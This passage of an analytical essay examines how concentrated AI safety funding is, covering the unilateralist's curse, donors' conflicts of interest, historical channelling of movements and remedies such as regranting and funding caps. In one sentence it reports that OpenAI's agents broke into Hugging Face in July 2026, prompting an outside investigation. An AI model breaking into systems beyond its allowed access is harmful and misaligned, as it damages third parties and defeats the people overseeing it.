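For these reasons, Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was trying to attract donors, and it wrote this before its AI safety giving more than doubled in 2026. But it also recommended two funders that compete with it for donors, which makes its concern about concentration more credible.

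Lewars also objects to relying on a single institution. He doesn't suggest any misconduct at Coefficient Giving, but argues that a scandal or financial loss there would do much wider damage than the collapse of FTX, which funded a smaller part of effective altruism. He also has doubts about one organisation making both small and very large grants, and these extend to GiveWell. Small charities have reported long delays there when they needed a quick decision to avoid running out of money. He would prefer specialists to make small first grants, other funders to help promising groups grow, and GiveWell to pay for the best programmes at very large scale.

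Finally, a dominant funder influences which projects researchers propose. If researchers know which topics Coefficient Giving likes, they will write proposals on those topics. This effect is hard to measure because ideas that nobody proposed don't appear in records of rejected applications.

### Would more grantmakers do better?

Lewars concedes that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving can probably spend the next dollar better than a new foundation could, because they have years of experience and a second foundation needs its own finance department. He accepts these disadvantages to make the field more resilient later. This is less attractive to someone who expects AI's outcome to be decided in the next three years. Lewars would reduce the disadvantages by expanding existing grantmakers that give tens of millions of dollars a year rather than creating new ones.

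New foundations may also take staff from old ones. The OpenAI Foundation has hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease, as well as the person who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor. Lewars replies that about 260,000 aid professionals recently lost their jobs, so foundations can recruit outside effective altruism. This answers the concern well for global health, but less well for AI safety, where grantmakers have to judge technical research and experienced people are scarce.

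Two grantmakers can also accidentally fund the same budget twice. Lewars considers the effort of preventing this a real drawback, though a modest one if there are only a few large funders and they share their plans.

He takes the unilateralist's curse more seriously. When several funders can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether a harmful project goes ahead, even if all the others would refuse it. Suppose each funder independently has a 10% chance of approving a particular harmful project and a 50% chance of rejecting a particular good one.

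| Number of funders | Chance that at least one approves the harmful project | Chance that all reject the good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 3% |
| 15 | 79% | below 0.01% |

With more funders, more good projects therefore get funded, but so do more bad ones. This is worth it when a bad project only wastes money, but not when it might reveal how to make a dangerous weapon. The table overstates both effects, since real funders read the same reports and often make the same mistakes.

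Lewars answers that the new AI wealth could support perhaps fifteen large funders at most, not hundreds. They could discuss grants with each other and hold back when most of the others objected, whereas a lone funder has no peers to talk it out of a mistake. But if funders always followed the majority, they would also reject good projects that only one of them had recognised, so it makes more sense to follow the majority only on grants that could do serious harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried something similar in 2026, when it asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and dangers people disputed.

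Lewars has a stake in this debate because he runs an advisory firm and a small global health fund that he wants to grow. His argument also omits the risk that a second Coefficient Giving could make the field more dependent on AI share prices, even as it reduced dependence on one grantmaker. By his own account, only Anthropic's co-founders, the OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could match Good Ventures' resources, and all of them would bring wealth from AI companies.

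New donors may spread out on their own. In Asterisk's discussion, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expected well under half of the new money to follow the lead of established grantmakers like his.

### Who pays to scrutinise AI companies?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Berger told Smith that such expertise would not exist without philanthropy, because governments move too slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

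The grant gives little reason to suspect a bias towards OpenAI, since most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook shares. A sceptic might sooner suspect a bias towards OpenAI's rival Anthropic, because Moskovitz and Tuna invested in it early and a co-founder of Open Philanthropy works there. Berger denies that Coefficient Giving is an "Anthropic Foundation" and says it has no personal stake in the rivalry. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving tried to influence the investigation.

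OpenAI had much more direct power, because it controlled access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. It paid no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credit for its models.

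Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This is good evidence that the company's power over access affected how they presented the findings, but it does not show that the findings were wrong.

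Commenters on the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* disagreed about how independent the work was. One objected that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. Another argued that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit the text and refuse to invite the same people again. A third pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its first data proved insufficient.

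A funder that owns shares in a company could have a conflict of interest even if the company never intervenes. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation paid an evaluator whose warning reduced OpenAI's value by 1%. On Ransohoff's figures, the foundation's stake would lose $2.2 billion, almost nine times what it was expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. The foundation might still fund the evaluator, and might even welcome the warning, but outsiders would have reason to ask which evaluators it had decided not to fund.

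Anthropic employees could influence the field without telling any grantee what to write. If most of them prefer to fund groups that think Anthropic should keep building powerful models, those groups will grow faster than groups that want it to stop. One effective altruist proposed checking in five years whether wealth from Anthropic shares provides more than 40% of AI safety funding, and whether groups that recommended binding limits on AI companies had grown more slowly than average. Slow growth could also mean that the groups did poor work, so the test would be suggestive at best. So far nobody seems to have documented a case in which a donor with shares in an AI company changed an evaluator's findings.

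Several organisations have adopted safeguards before any such case appeared:

- METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of their models. Its policy used to be looser. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, once wrote that it was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.
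- The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates.
- Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the shares will go to that charity. It has no role in AI policy, so the value of those shares should not affect what Coefficient Giving funds there.

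These rules limit METR's funding and may not keep out all money tied to AI companies. METR competes with those companies for staff, and Barnes said that fundraising limited its hiring. By refusing employees' gifts, it gives up what may become the field's largest new source of money. But METR accepts grants from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, so money from Anthropic shares could still reach it if an Anthropic employee gave to a pooled fund and the fund's managers, rather than the employee, chose METR.

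### Have funders redirected movements before?

The best-known historical evidence comes from the American civil rights movement. In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared foundation grants with Black protest from the 1950s onwards. They found that foundations mostly reacted to protest that ordinary Black people and their institutions had started. The grants then went largely to moderate, professional organisations, such as those that fought cases in court.

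Rich donors may have tamed the movement by paying for its least disruptive parts. Or the movement may have needed lawyers and administrators to enforce the new laws it had won. Jenkins and Eckert's term, "channelling", falls between these two readings. The money encouraged some tactics over others, but it didn't create the movement and doesn't fully explain why protest declined.

The NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, had campaigned mainly against lynching and other racist violence. In the 1920s it sought money from the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, whose directors were more interested in other issues. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in 2019 that the negotiations helped move the NAACP towards lawsuits over segregated education. She calls this "movement capture", which can happen even when funder and grantee broadly share the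 same goals.

The NAACP had its own reasons to change course. Its federal bill against lynching had failed in the Senate in 1922, Black parents cared a great deal about schools, and one of its leaders sat on the Garland Fund's board. The lawsuits eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so a critic of Francis could say that the funder helped the NAACP find a better strategy. Francis would reply that success in education does not show what a better-funded campaign against violence might have achieved. The case is also an early example of the risk of relying on wealth held in shares. The Garland Fund promised the NAACP $100,000 in 1930, but the fund's assets shrank in the Depression and it paid only a small part of that amount.

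Both studies suggest that funders are more likely to influence a field by choosing whom to fund than by telling grantees what to do, but neither can show how strong that influence is in AI safety. The civil rights movement had members, churches and local branches that could continue without foundation money, while many AI safety organisations have little income besides grants.

### Is large-scale giving democratic?

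Even a funder with excellent judgement exercises power that nobody voted for. Rob Reich, the Stanford political theorist, and Berger have argued about this for some 15 years, most recently in the discussion that Asterisk published. (The magazine discloses that it receives money from Coefficient Giving.)

Reich defines large-scale philanthropy as the use of private wealth for public influence, and thinks it deserves scrutiny more than gratitude. He imagines Bill Gates watching a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and deciding to try the curriculum in America. Reich has ideas about schools too, but he can't pay to test them on other people's children. He doesn't think tax law should subsidise that power merely because donors are expressing their values.

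He does see a role for donors, who can pay for long experiments that governments and companies would not risk, because governments focus on the next election and companies on profit. If an experiment works, the donor should take the results to the public and its elected representatives, who decide whether to expand it.

Berger sees a billionaire's giving as broadly continuous with that of someone who gives a few hundred dollars, because both act on their own idea of a better world. He thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves people too little freedom. He also points to those whom elections leave out. Children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine can't vote in America, farm animals can't vote anywhere, and people who would move into a city if it built more homes can't yet vote there.

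Reich concedes that most of his theory covers giving within one democracy and that aid abroad can be worthwhile, though he still considers such aid second best to a capable local government. Berger agrees that parts of the tax system favour the rich, including the tax break for donated shares and a deduction that is worth more to people with higher tax rates.

Berger's argument is strongest for funding a malaria vaccine, which gives poor people something they want without taking control of a law away from voters. It is weaker for lobbying on AI policy, because the citizens who would live under the rules can vote. The fact that future generations can't vote is a reason to fund research on their behalf, but not necessarily to fund one donor's preferred bill. Reich himself warns that the danger of plutocracy grows as donors get closer to changing policy.

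Adding funders would answer only part of Reich's objection. If there were ten foundations instead of one, critics would have more places to seek money, but the public would have no more control over them. Reich still recommends that busy donors give through organisations such as Coefficient Giving, because he would rather see money spent than left in an account. Following this advice would increase the concentration that worries Lewars.

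### What can reduce the dependence?

Some remedies increase the number of people who choose grants, and others the number of fortunes that pay for them.

| Remedy | More independent decisions? | More sources of wealth? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on one funder's share | Yes, if others fill the gap | Yes, if others fill the gap |
| Matching | Only if it attracts new donors | Only if it attracts new donors |
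| Regranting | Yes | No |
| S-process | Yes | Only if several donors join |
| Public money | Yes | Yes |

A limit on how much major funders contribute can work well for one organisation. GiveWell (2017) describes a policy that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures may cover at most 20% of its operating expenses. The cap does not apply to their donations to the charities GiveWell recommends.

Strictly limiting the share of every group's budget that can come from one funder would reduce the field's funding. If every AI safety group took no more than half of its budget from Coefficient Giving, Coefficient could only match the $850 million from other funders in 2026, giving about $150 million less than planned. With a 20% limit, it could give only about $210 million. Limits are therefore best kept for groups whose value depends on independence, such as evaluators and policy organisations.

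Funders use the same arithmetic to attract other donors through matching. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want less than half of their money from any single source, so another donor's dollar can allow Good Ventures to give a dollar more. Coefficient Giving has also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, promised Lightcone Commons $10 million if others gave $10 million. The first round was originally expected to distribute $15–25 million and now seems likely to distribute about $45 million. The match may have helped, but some of the other donors might have given anyway.

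Regranting gives other people part of a donor's budget to spend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 "speculators", each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. One of them can back an idea that the others dislike. But the money still comes from the same few donors, and regrantors lose their budgets if it runs out, as happened at the Future Fund when FTX collapsed.

The same fund makes its larger grants through the S-process. Each recommender estimates how much good an applicant could do with its first dollars and how quickly the benefit falls as it receives more. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to allocate money, and the donors decide how much influence each recommender gets. A project can get funded because one recommender is enthusiastic, even if the rest are not. This helps unusual ideas but also exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse.

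In 2026 Manifund recorded twelve recommenders and, for the first time, two donors. The track for projects that promote freedom received $31 million after an estimate of $2–4 million, so the donors clearly did not simply follow an advance plan. The process also caused confusion and delays, and some projects that evaluators had recommended received nothing through it. The donors still made the final decisions, and they withdrew from one recommended grant after objecting to the recipient's public statements.

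Public money depends least on the value of AI shares, because governments tax the whole economy. A government agency can also have legal powers that no charity has. With a legal right of access, it could investigate a company without worrying about being invited back. One critic of the OpenAI investigation wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

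Governments are not yet a dependable alternative to the field's main funders. Berger told Smith that their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Public programmes can also include company money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million. And a government that wants to attract AI companies may not welcome some warnings about them. Astralis, which wants to be free to work on AI policy in several countries, refuses money from governments as well as from AI companies.
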